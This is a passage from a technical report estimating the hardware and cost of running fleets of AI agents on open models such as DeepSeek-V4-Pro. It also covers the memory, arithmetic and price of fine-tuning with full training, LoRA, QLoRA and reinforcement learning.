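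|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 103 | 82,770 | $0.008 |
| GB300 | 168 | 21,937 | $0.029 |
| GB300 | 234 | 6,029 | $0.11 |
| GB200 | 113 | 30,877 | $0.02 |
| GB200 | 171 | 12,467 | $0.04 |
| GB200 | 229 | 4,622 | $0.11 |
| B200 | 159 | 14,626 | $0.033 |
| B200 | 227 | 4,054 | $0.12 |

These totals are high because they count every prompt token, including those read from the cache. Only about one token in 130 is generated by the model, so the GB300's 82,770 tokens per second amounts to roughly 600 tokens of output per second.

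At around 230 tokens per second per user, the three chips cost almost the same per token. The GB300 has an advantage at lower speeds, where its extra memory lets it hold many more sessions. Such set-ups also take in bursts of new prompts, and SemiAnalysis warns that users wait longer for the first token as a result.

The differences between chips are less certain than the trade-off. For some set-ups that split prefill from decode, SemiAnalysis divides the total by only one of the two groups of chips, which overstates their per-chip figures. The figures also change as the software improves. On another page, SemiAnalysis gives 7,947 tokens per second for the B200 at 159 tokens per second per user, barely half the number in the table. In August 2026, changes to vLLM made the B200 cheaper than the MI355X on V4-Pro within a week.

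### Tokens per agent-hour

SemiAnalysis' data can also be used to estimate how much work one agent creates. In the V4-Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and the 90th percentiles were 272,000 and 2,200. Averages matter more than medians because a few long requests account for much of the total work. The reported percentiles closely follow a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), so the averages should be about 130,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

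The median gap between steps is 3.84 seconds, and about a tenth of the gaps last more than a minute, probably because a person has to reply. Without those longer gaps, the same method gives an average of about 8 seconds.

At 20 tokens per second, an agent step that writes 1,000 tokens takes about a minute: 50 seconds of writing, 5 seconds of waiting for the first token and 8 seconds of tool use. At 100 tokens per second, with a 2-second wait for the first token, the same step takes about 20 seconds. An agent therefore reads about 8 million tokens and writes 60,000 an hour at the slow speed, compared with 23 million and 180,000 at the fast one. About 95% of the tokens it reads should come from the cache.

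### A fleet of 1 to 30,000 agents

The following estimate is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300s, with agents that work without a break.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per agent | 20 tokens/s | 100 tokens/s |
| Steps per hour | 60 | 180 |
| Input and output per step | 130,000 and 1,000 tokens | 130,000 and 1,000 tokens |
| KV cache per token | 5 KB | 30 KB |
| Agents per GPU | 57.5 | 6.3 |
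| Rent per GPU-hour | $4 | $8 |

The low figure for the cache follows from the model's design, but real servers use more memory per token. Eight B300s have about 1,340 GB left after loading the weights, and they held 43 million tokens, so each token took at most 31 KB. Some of the difference is waste. Quilici and colleagues describe a change to one caching program that cut V4's storage per token almost twentyfold by keeping only the useful parts.

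The low case takes its number of agents per GPU from AgentPerf, an Artificial Analysis test that counts how many agents a system can serve at a set minimum speed. Wccftech reports Nvidia's result as 57.5 agents per GB300, probably at the slowest of the test's three speeds (20, 60 and 180 tokens per second). The match is only approximate because AgentPerf uses its own tasks.

The high case starts from the table above. A fast agent needs about 6,550 tokens per second, including cached tokens, so a GB300 that handles 82,770 tokens per second can serve 12.6 such agents. The estimate halves that number because of how SemiAnalysis counts chips and because an operator needs spare capacity for bursts.

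The rents are assumptions. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs MI355X Performance per Dollar* puts a large owner's cost at $2.31 per GB300-hour, and a renter also pays the owner's profit. Fleets start at eight GPUs and grow by eight at a time.

| Agents | Tokens/s, read and written | Tokens/s, written only | KV cache | GPUs | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200–6,550 | 17–50 | 0.65–3.9 GB | 8 | $770–1,540 |
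| 100 | 220,000–655,000 | 1,700–5,000 | 65–390 GB | 8–16 | $770–3,070 |
| 1,000 | 2.2–6.6 million | 17,000–50,000 | 0.65–3.9 TB | 24–160 | $2,300–30,700 |
| 30,000 | 66–197 million | 0.5–1.5 million | 20–117 TB | 528–4,752 | $51,000–912,000 |

Sharing servers lowers the cost per agent most when there are few agents. In the low case, the daily cost per agent is $770 for one agent, $7.70 for 100 and $2.30 for 1,000. The servers are nearly full by then, so the cost falls only to $1.70 with 30,000 agents. In the high case, it levels off at about $30 once there are 100 agents.

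The low GPU count also depends on a compact cache. If 30,000 agents needed 117 TB, each of the 528 GPUs would have to hold 222 GB of cache. A GB300 has 288 GB of memory, and in groups of eight the weights take up 120 GB on each GPU, which leaves at most 168 GB for cache. The operator would need to spread the experts over a larger group of GPUs, use ordinary memory or rent more GPUs.

Fleets of this size already exist. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents ran. On these assumptions, that many agents would need 24 to 192 GPUs and cost $2,300 to $37,000 a day. Anthropic reportedly runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its most-used internal platform. Both companies use their own closed models, which may need far more or far less hardware than V4-Pro.

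In the same Nvidia results, the older H200 served only 1.4 agents per chip, so 30,000 agents would need about 21,000 H200s. Much of the difference from newer chips comes from the H200's smaller memory, since eight H200s have only about 170 GB left after loading V4-Pro.

### A cheaper model for agents

Choosing a model built for this work can also cut the cost. The model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* activates about a sixth as many parameters as V4-Pro when processing input and a third as many when generating output. An agent's average step has about 6,500 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so the smaller model needs about a fifth of V4-Pro's arithmetic. If arithmetic were the only limit, the low case for 30,000 agents would fall from 528 GPUs to about 100.

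The cache shrinks by a similar factor. At 890 bytes per token, an agent with 130,000 tokens of history needs about 0.12 GB, and 30,000 agents need 3.5 TB. Long histories also add little computation. DeepSeek reports that the arithmetic for each generated token grows by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

The company claims that V4.1-Flash can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, but this figure is hard to check. It concedes that the model trails much larger ones on scientific work that needs expert knowledge. A cheaper agent that fails more often may need more steps, which would reduce the savings.

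### Renting, paying per token or owning a machine

Someone with only a few agents can avoid idle GPUs by paying a hosting company per token. Hosts usually charge different prices for cached input, new input and output. In late 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.028, $0.28 and $0.42 per million tokens for V3.2. V4-Pro is larger, so the comparison below ranges from those prices to five times those prices. It assumes that each agent works all day and that 95% of its input is cached.

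| Cost per agent per day | 20 tokens/s | 100 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, low prices | $8 | $25 |
| Hosted, high prices | $41 | $123 |
| Rented GPUs, 1 agent | $770 | $1,540 |
| Rented GPUs, 1,000 agents | $2.30 | $31 |

For one agent, using a host is at least twelve times cheaper than renting eight GPUs. At the slow speed, renting becomes cheaper at between 19 and 94 agents, depending on the host's prices. At the fast speed, renting is cheaper from 13 agents if the host's prices are high, but never quite becomes cheaper if they are low. These break-even points assume the agents run nonstop. If they work eight hours a day and the GPUs stay rented overnight, breaking even takes three times as many agents.

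Closed models cost far more. SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on its 610 billion recorded tokens, or about $4.90 per million including cached ones, while the hosted prices assumed here average $0.04 to $0.22 per million.

Price comparisons leave out some advantages of renting. Renters can run a model they have modified, and no host sees their prompts or can cut off their account.

A desktop owner has the same control, but the hardware serves only one agent. Four linked DGX Sparks cost about $25,000, or $23 a day over three years, before electricity. They run GLM-5.2, which is about half the size of V4-Pro, and generate about 20 tokens per second. With the cache kept between steps, reading 6,500 new tokens takes about 13 seconds and a whole step takes a little over a minute, close to the slow agent in the table. For one agent that works around the clock, the desktop therefore costs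 about as much as a hosted model, though the agent's subagents would have to run one at a time. Buying these machines for 30,000 agents would cost $750 million, while renting GPUs for them would cost $19 million to $333 million a year.

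## Memory and GPUs needed for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it. Full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, needs four to eight times the memory of the 16-bit weights, plus memory to process the training text. Other methods train a small number of added parameters and need little more memory than running the model.

### What a training step keeps in memory

In each training step, the software runs some text through the model and measures how badly the model predicted it. It then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each trained parameter would affect that error. The resulting numbers, one for every trained parameter, are called gradients. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the parameters.

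*SONAR-MOE* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of data that a GPU holds during fine-tuning: the weights, the gradients, the optimizer state and the activations. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Activations are the numbers that pass between layers. Inference can discard them as soon as the next layer has used them, but training has to keep them for the backward pass.

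For a 7B model stored entirely at 16 bits, the weights take 14 GB, the gradients 14 GB and the optimizer's two averages 28 GB, for a total of 56 GB. Many programs also keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights and store the averages at 32 bits, because a single adjustment is often too small to change a 16-bit weight. That raises the total to 112 GB. LLaMA Factory, a free fine-tuning program, lists estimates of 60 GB and 120 GB for these two set-ups.

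Mittal and colleagues measured a peak of 55.6 GB when training OLMoE, the small mixture-of-experts model from the laptop tests above. That almost exactly matches the 16-bit figure of eight bytes per parameter, which comes to 55.4 GB for the model's 6.92 billion parameters. The activations added almost nothing because the researchers trained on two short texts at a time, and because the software frees activations during the backward pass as the gradients build up.

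Updating each layer's experts as soon as their gradients were ready, then immediately deleting those gradients, further reduced peak memory to 43.6 GB. The model's error on unseen text stayed within 0.003 of the ordinary method's. However, the software can no longer use a common safeguard against unstable training, which is to shrink all the gradients together when their combined size is too large. It still does this for the parameters outside the experts.

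### DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs

Activations take up far more memory when each GPU processes a lot of text at once. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) breaks down memory use for DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits on 256 GPUs, before any memory-saving measures. The last column multiplies the per-GPU figures by 256.

| Data | Memory per GPU | All 256 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
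| Weights and gradients | 36.4 GB | 9.3 TB |
| Master weights and optimizer state | 32.1 GB | 8.2 TB |
| Activations | 131.0 GB | 33.5 TB |
| Total | 199.5 GB | 51.1 TB |

The total per GPU is two and a half times the memory of an H100. The first two rows add up to about 26 bytes per parameter, compared with 16 in the 7B example, probably because many GPUs keep their own copies of the parts of the model outside the experts.

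Nvidia describes several ways to shrink the activations. One is to multiply by the router's weight for each chosen expert before applying the expert's last matrix, whereas software normally multiplies the finished output. The result is the same, but the output no longer has to be stored for the backward pass, which saves 26.3 GB per GPU with no drawback. Storing some activations in 8 bits saves about 16 GB. Discarding results that are easy to recompute saves 42.4 GB and adds less than 5% more arithmetic, whereas recomputing whole layers would add about 33%.

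If these savings add up in full, the total falls to about 115 GB per GPU, which fits on an H200 but not on an H100. The software can also move activations to the server's ordinary memory while the GPU works on something else. In one DeepSeek-V3 set-up, this cut memory from 169 to 151 GB and slowed training by 1.6%.

Training on fewer or shorter texts at a time further reduces the memory used by activations, but not the memory in the other rows. At 8 to 16 bytes for each of the 685 billion parameters that Nvidia counts, that memory comes to at least 5.5 to 11 TB.

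### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this by leaving the model's own weights alone. It adds two small matrices to each large one and trains only those:

new W = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

W is an original matrix with m rows and n columns. B is m × r and A is r × n, so B × A has the same shape as W. The user chooses the rank r, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Full fine-tuning trains all m × n numbers in W, while LoRA trains the r × (m + n) numbers in A and B. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

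In Llama 2 7B, many of the attention matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the LoRA matrices B and A together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many. Only B and A need gradients and optimizer state.

The frozen weights still take up memory. At 16 bits, full fine-tuning needs about 134 MB for this matrix, including gradients and optimizer state. LoRA needs 33.6 MB for the frozen matrix and 1 MB for B and A, including their gradients and optimizer state. LoRA trains 128 times fewer parameters but uses only about four times less memory, because nearly all of that memory holds the frozen weights.

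The trained matrices, known as an adapter, are stored in a small separate file. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, points out that one server can therefore keep a single copy of the model with many adapters and serve differently tuned versions to different users at the same time.

### QLoRA

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, shrank the frozen weights as well. Their method works as follows:

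1. The software converts the original weights to NF4, the 4-bit format described above.
2. It then compresses the scales, a step called double quantization. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights costs 0.5 bits per weight. Storing the scales in 8 bits, in groups of 256 that share one 32-bit scale of their own, cuts this to 0.127 bits and saves about 3 GB on a 65B model.
3. To use a matrix, the software converts it back to 16 bits, multiplies, and adds the output of the LoRA matrices, which are always at 16 bits.
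4. In the backward pass, gradients flow through the frozen weights to the LoRA matrices, and the optimizer changes only those.
5. If a long text makes the GPU run out of memory, a paged optimizer moves the optimizer state to the computer's ordinary memory and brings it back when needed.

For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the frozen weights now take 8.7 MB, which brings the total to about 9.7 MB, compared with 35 MB for LoRA and 134 MB for full fine-tuning.

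Dettmers and colleagues trained a 7B model on one text at a time. The model's 4-bit weights took 5,048 MB and the LoRA adapters' parameters took 26 MB. Activation data for the adapters took 567 MB, or 18 MB when the software recomputed activations instead of storing them. Smaller adapters would therefore save very little memory, so the researchers put an adapter on every layer.

The best-known result in the QLoRA paper was fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 65B, then among the largest open models. The paper estimated that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning would need more than 780 GB of memory, while QLoRA needed less than 48 GB. Training took 24 hours on one 48 GB professional GPU, using about 9,000 examples. The resulting model, Guanaco 65B, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The memory saving has held up better than that score, which means little today. The researchers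 themselves called chatbot benchmarks of the time untrustworthy.

The QLoRA paper claims that the method matches full fine-tuning, but its evidence for large models is weaker. The largest model fully fine-tuned in the paper's own experiments had 7 billion parameters. On models from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the paper compared QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA, and the two averaged 53.1 and 53.0 on the MMLU exam. This shows that 4-bit storage does little harm to LoRA, but not that LoRA matches full fine-tuning. On an 11-billion-parameter model, the published score for full fine-tuning was 62.0, about a point above both LoRA and QLoRA.

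### GPU counts for the five models

LLaMA Factory also gives memory rules for models of any size. A model with x billion parameters needs 8x to 18x GB for full fine-tuning, 2x GB for LoRA on 16-bit weights and x/2 GB for QLoRA at 4 bits. The table divides the memory by the 80 GB of an H100 and, for the three largest models, rounds up to whole eight-GPU servers. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, the last column uses the size of the 4-bit release.

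| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA on 16-bit weights | QLoRA on 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 60–120 GB, 1–2 H100s | 16 GB, 1 H100 | 6 GB, 1 H100 |
| 70B | 600–1,200 GB, 8–15 H100s | 160 GB, 2 H100s | 48 GB, 1 H100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4–12.1 TB, 72–152 H100s | 1.3 TB, 24 H100s | 0.34 TB, 8 H100s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.8–28.8 TB, 160–360 H100s | 3.2 TB, 40 H100s | 0.87 TB, 16 H100s |
| Kimi K3 | 22.4–50.4 TB, 280–632 H100s | 5.6 TB, 72 H100s | 1.56 TB, 24 H100s |

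The small models need much less than an H100. A 7B model fits on an 8 GB graphics card with QLoRA, and LLaMA Factory has supported tuning a 70B model on two 24 GB cards since March 2024.

The figure of 24 H100s for LoRA on DeepSeek-V3 matches the minimum given by HPC-AI, the company that makes the training software Colossal-AI, for rank 8 and texts of at most 256 tokens. Longer texts would need more GPUs. HPC-AI describes its set-up as needing nearly ten times less hardware than before, which implies that full fine-tuning took 200 H100s or more. The table's range of 72 to 152 for full fine-tuning is therefore probably too low for a practical job.

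The rows for V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are the least certain because they extrapolate from rules written for models up to 70B. LoRA on V4-Pro would fill 40 H100s, so 48 is more realistic. Both developers released 4-bit weights, which would have to be expanded before full fine-tuning or 16-bit LoRA. Training adapters directly on the released weights avoids this step. In principle, one server of eight B300s, with 2,304 GB of memory, could train Kimi K3 adapters this way.

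### Which parts of a mixture-of-experts model to train

Training adapters only on attention saves memory because the experts hold almost all the parameters, but it is a poor choice. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested adapters on three models of 20 to 30 billion parameters from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI. They trained each model on maths problems or on sorting user requests by intent, then measured how much general ability it had lost. The versions in the table have similar numbers of trained parameters, and the scores are averages over the three models and two tasks.

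| Trained parts | Score on the new task | Change in general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Change in following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 61.7 | −10.4 | −7.9 |
| Experts only | 68.6 | −3.3 | −3.6 |
| Experts and router | 68.1 | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Attention and experts | 67.0 | −1.8 | −1.0 |

Training only attention gave the worst results on every measure. Training only the experts gave the best score on the new task, while training both lowered that score by 1.6 points but preserved more of the model's general ability.

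The adapter in this comparison was a single side branch that all the experts in a layer shared. Li and colleagues then added LoRA to each expert's own matrices, and even rank 1 scored 68.5 on the new tasks, while general knowledge rose by 0.8 points and instruction following fell by 1.4. Rank 2 scored 69.1 but lost more general ability. A separate side branch for each expert scored only 64.7. The researchers explain that a change inside an expert's matrices passes through the processing the expert has already learned, so a very small adapter can alter its output in many ways.

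Adapters on every expert still take little memory compared with the model's weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers of 256 experts, each with three matrices, and rank-1 adapters on all of them have 411 million parameters. The adapters, their gradients and the optimizer state take 3.3 GB at 16 bits. Thinking Machines divides the total rank by the number of experts that each token uses, so in V3 a total rank of 256 becomes 32 per expert. At that rank, the same training state takes about 105 GB, while the model's 16-bit weights take 1.3 TB.

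A bigger difficulty is that each expert gets little training data. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert trains on one token in 32, and experts suited to subjects outside the fine-tuning data may get almost none.

In pre-training, developers often add a penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, because an overloaded expert slows the rest and can cause sudden jumps in memory use. In fine-tuning, the penalty mostly does harm. Li and colleagues measured an average score of 68.5 without it, 66.8 with a coefficient of 0.001 and 58.6 with 0.1. A narrow task probably should use some experts more than others, which the penalty discourages. Their results also favour freezing the router unless a task clearly needs different routing.

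### A 671B model on a few graphics cards

The experts can also stay in a server's ordinary memory during training, as they can during inference. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes LoRA fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 in which the GPUs run attention and the CPU runs the experts. The CPU also computes the experts' part of the backward pass, so gradients can reach the earlier layers.

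The graphics cards needed about 70 GB of memory in total, compared with roughly 1,400 GB to hold the whole model at 16 bits. The developers advertise this for two to four RTX 4090s, a consumer card with 24 GB. Two standard cards have only 48 GB in total, but the test machine had two 48 GB versions, for a total of 96 GB. Three standard cards would have 72 GB, which leaves almost nothing to spare, so four is the practical number.

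The GPUs are the only consumer parts in the machine. It also needs 1.2 to 1.3 TB of system memory, about the size of V3's experts at 16 bits, and the test used a server-class Xeon processor. Training ran at 40 tokens per second, so a million tokens would take almost seven hours, which is slow but usable for a few thousand short examples.

After fine-tuning, V3's score on multiple-choice questions from a medical test for African settings rose from 58% to 79%. The score of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a much smaller model, rose from 6% to 48%. Since 6% is far worse than guessing, some of the smaller model's gain must come from learning to answer in the expected format, and the same may be true of V3. The developers say they tested mostly single datasets of 20,000 examples or fewer, and that they meant to show the system works rather than to establish how well it learns.

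They also describe adding LoRA only to the attention matrices, the placement that did worst in Li and colleagues' tests. With this set-up, a few graphics cards can adapt a 671B model, but the result may be clearly worse than a cluster could get by training the experts too.

### Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Because these GPU counts differ so much between methods, it matters whether LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines argues that it usually does. Its researchers tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, for every version. They measured how well the models predicted text from an instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset. High-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same result, as long as the adapters covered all layers and the dataset was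 not too large for them.

Thinking Machines cites earlier work that found models can store about 2 bits per parameter, and notes that a typical dataset contains about 1 bit of information per token. By this estimate, a rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 0.70 billion parameters, could memorise roughly 1.4 billion tokens, and a rank-16 adapter about 90 million. These limits are approximate, because useful learning needs less than memorising every token, and training slows down before an adapter is full. Still, a hundred thousand examples should fit easily, while a large part of a pre-training dataset would not.

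Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity because the model learns only whether each answer was right, which is about 1 bit per attempt. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each gave at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on the 8B model has 3 million parameters. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in that experiment even at rank 1. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on the study, reports the same result on a different model, with 3 billion parameters, though only over 500 training steps.

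Thinking Machines also found that using a large batch of examples at each step hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, whatever the rank. Both methods did best with small batches, so this mainly affects people who want to finish faster by spreading a job over many GPUs.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024). The final version appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with the subtitle "An Illusion of Equivalence". They compared the two methods by breaking the weight matrices each produced into separate directions and ranking these by strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the model's existing strong directions, while LoRA added new strong ones that resembled none of the originals. The researchers call these new directions intruder dimensions.

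They then weakened the intruder dimensions after training. This made the models much better at predicting the kind of text they had seen in pre-training and only slightly worse at the new task, which is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting. Intruder dimensions appeared in a 7B model at ranks as high as 256 and vanished at 2,048 in a version trained on maths.

Despite this, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning in the researchers' tests, even when both did equally well on the new task. Some learning rates and scaling factors could make it forget more while barely changing its score on the new task. It also forgot more when they trained one model on several tasks in turn, because each round added new intruder dimensions.

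The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Thinking Machines measured how well a model learns new material, while Shuttleworth and colleagues measured mainly what it loses. For one round of tuning on a modest dataset, both support LoRA. For a model updated every month with new data, Shuttleworth and colleagues' results favour full fine-tuning, or training a new adapter on all the data each time. Thinking Machines also recommends a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. High learning rates seem to make intruder dimensions more likely, so a user who follows that advice should test the model's old abilities as well as the new one.

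It is less clear whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning on harder tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at writing code and working with long texts. Some of those gaps may come from datasets that were too large for the adapters, or from adapters that covered too few layers. Dettmers and colleagues found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when the adapters covered only some of the attention matrices.

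Li and colleagues did not settle the question for mixture-of-experts models, because they compared LoRA with other low-memory methods and with training only the last layer, which scored 39.4. Their study is better evidence for where to put the adapters. Thinking Machines did test a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, but Kimi K3 is about ninety times larger. If the capacity argument is right, LoRA should do at least as well on Kimi K3, because a larger model has more adapter parameters at the same rank, so the same data would fill less of their capacity.

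## Computation and price of a fine-tuning job

A fine-tuning job needs enough GPUs to meet its memory requirement, and its running time on them depends on the amount of computation. That amount depends on the number of active parameters in the model, the number of training tokens, and the FLOP per parameter per token. Tokens are counted on every pass through the dataset, so four passes over 25 million tokens count as 100 million training tokens.

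### Counting the arithmetic

Thinking Machines derives the FLOP count by following one weight matrix through a training step. In the forward pass, the software multiplies the matrix by the layer's input to get the output. In the backward pass, it multiplies the matrix by an error signal from the later layers to get the signal for the earlier ones. It then multiplies the input by the error signal to get the gradient. Each of these operations takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the three together take six FLOP:

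full fine-tuning FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LoRA leaves the original matrix frozen, so it skips that matrix's gradient. It still needs the other two operations, because the text and the error signal have to pass through the whole model. For a square matrix with N rows and a LoRA rank of r, the arithmetic as a share of full fine-tuning is:

LoRA share = 2/3 + 2r/N

With 4,096 rows, the share is 67% at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256, so at ordinary ranks LoRA needs about four FLOP per active parameter per token. Both formulas, like the rule for inference, leave out part of the arithmetic for attention.

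The table applies them to 100 million training tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | H100-hours, full | H100-hours, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP | 4 | 3 |
| 70B | 4.2 × 10^19 | 2.8 × 10^19 | 39 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.2 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 21 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.9 × 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 27 | 18 |
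| Kimi K3 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 4.2 × 10^19 | 58 | 39 |

The hours are based on the assumption that the chips reach 30% of their full speed. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, a post for the GPU-rental company Beam, Huynh (2026) conservatively estimates that LoRA fine-tuning of an 8B model processes 14 million tokens an hour on an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. That is 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP an hour, or 40% of an A100's full speed. Large mixture-of-experts models probably reach a lower percentage because their GPUs spend more time exchanging data.

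Full fine-tuning of V4-Pro needs at least 160 H100s to have enough memory. Together, they would finish the 27 H100-hours of training in about ten minutes, so loading the weights and testing the set-up could easily take longer than the training.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more

Supervised fine-tuning uses existing text, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model on text it writes itself. The model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that DeepSeek introduced, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem, so it needs several attempts per problem before it can make an update.

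Writing a token takes two FLOP per active parameter, and training on it afterwards takes six with full fine-tuning or four with LoRA. Ignoring the prompts, which are usually short in maths training, this gives:

reinforcement learning FLOP = 8 × active parameters × generated tokens

LoRA reduces the 8 to 6. Some versions of GRPO also run a frozen reference copy of the model over each attempt, which adds 2.

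Reinforcement learning therefore needs only a third to a half more arithmetic per token than supervised training, but it uses many more tokens. Suppose a developer trains LoRA adapters on Kimi K3 with a single pass through 10,000 maths problems. Supervised training on one written solution of 5,000 tokens per problem processes 50 million tokens and takes 4 × 104 billion × 50 million, or 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP. Reinforcement learning with 16 attempts of the same length per problem generates 800 million tokens and takes 6 × 104 billion × 800 million, or 5.0 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 24 times as much.

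The model also learns less from each token, about 1,000 times less by Thinking Machines' estimate, because it receives only one score for an attempt thousands of tokens long.

Agents add a cost for reading, because without prefix caching the server processes the whole history of the task again at every step. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and tunes open models, gives the number of prompt tokens for a task of T steps as:

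prompt tokens without a cache = T × P + D × T × (T − 1) ÷ 2

If the first prompt has P = 5,000 tokens and each step adds D = 1,000, the server processes 1,475,000 prompt tokens over a 50-step task without a cache. With a perfect cache, it processes each token once, or 54,000 in total. Training requires running thousands of such tasks, so the extra processing caused by a poor cache can cost more than the training itself.

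### Published jobs, from $9 to $294,000

The cheapest well-documented job trained Tina, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) used rank-32 LoRA and GRPO on two L40S GPUs, which are cheaper than H100s. The best version used a dataset of about 7,000 maths problems. The model made four attempts at each of eight problems per step, and the best checkpoint came after 450 steps, about halfway through the data.

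The model made 14,400 attempts. If they averaged 2,500 tokens, in line with the lengths the researchers plot, the model wrote about 36 million tokens and the job took about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. The researchers put the price at $8 for training and $1 for evaluation, based on a rate of about $1 per GPU-hour.

The timings in the Tina paper suggest that the real price was higher than $9. The paper lists a full pass through the data at 14 hours and $14, but two GPUs running for 14 hours at $1 per GPU-hour would cost $28. The $9 job may therefore have cost about $17. The $9 price also assumes that the developer knows when to stop training. Longer training made Tina worse, and evaluating every checkpoint to find the best one raises the total for this version from $9 to $31.

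Wang and colleagues claim a 260-fold saving by comparing Tina's $14 with the $3,629 that an earlier project, DeepScaleR, spent on training every parameter of the same base model. The best Tina model used a dataset from another project, Open-RS, which spent $42 on training, so LoRA cost about a third as much on the same data.

The gain in ability is also smaller than it first appears. The best Tina model averaged 50.6% on six maths and science tests, compared with 41.2% for the untuned model, but the researchers chose the best of 17 checkpoints using those same tests, three of which have only 30 or 40 questions. Another Tina model led the untuned model by 7.2 points in a single-run comparison, but by 2.5 points when the researchers repeated those three tests ten times and added a seventh test.

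Ordinary supervised jobs cost a similar amount. In Huynh's example, training an 8B model with LoRA on 50 million tokens, or 10,000 to 15,000 examples read several times, takes 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP and about 3.6 hours on an A100, which Beam rents for $1.30 an hour. Training a 397-billion-parameter model with 17 billion active parameters on the same tokens takes about twice as much computation. Huynh puts the price of this larger job at $330 on Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service.

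DeepSeek's R1 is at the other end of the range. DeepSeek made this reasoning model from V3, mainly through reinforcement learning, and trained all the parameters. The figures usually quoted from its 2025 paper in *Nature* are about 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s and $294,000. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same computing speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The $294,000 is an estimate based on a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, not the amount DeepSeek paid.

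At full speed, 147,000 H800-hours would produce 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The real total depends on how much of that speed the job used:

| Share of full speed | Total computation for R1 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10% | 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 30% | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

The lower half of this range looks more likely, because a token count also gives a low figure. Thinking Machines cites the schedule for R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, as 10,400 steps of 32 questions with 16 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts. If we assume the attempts averaged 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, R1-Zero generated 27 to 53 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per token for each of V3's 37 billion active parameters, that takes 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.5% to 3% of what all 147,000 hours could deliver. The later stages of R1 would add to this.

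Such a low share is plausible because generating tokens leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle while data loads from memory. Tina's GPUs also ran at only about 2% to 3% of full speed. A reasonable central estimate for R1 is a few times 10^22 FLOP.

The table puts these jobs side by side. The token counts for Tina and R1 and all the FLOP figures are estimates.

| Job | Method | Tokens | GPU-hours | FLOP | Price |
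|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tina, 1.5B | LoRA, reinforcement learning | 36 million | 8–16 (L40S) | 3 × 10^17 | $9–17 |
| 8B model | LoRA, supervised | 50 million | 3.6 (A100) | 1.6 × 10^18 | $5 rented, $22 on Tinker |
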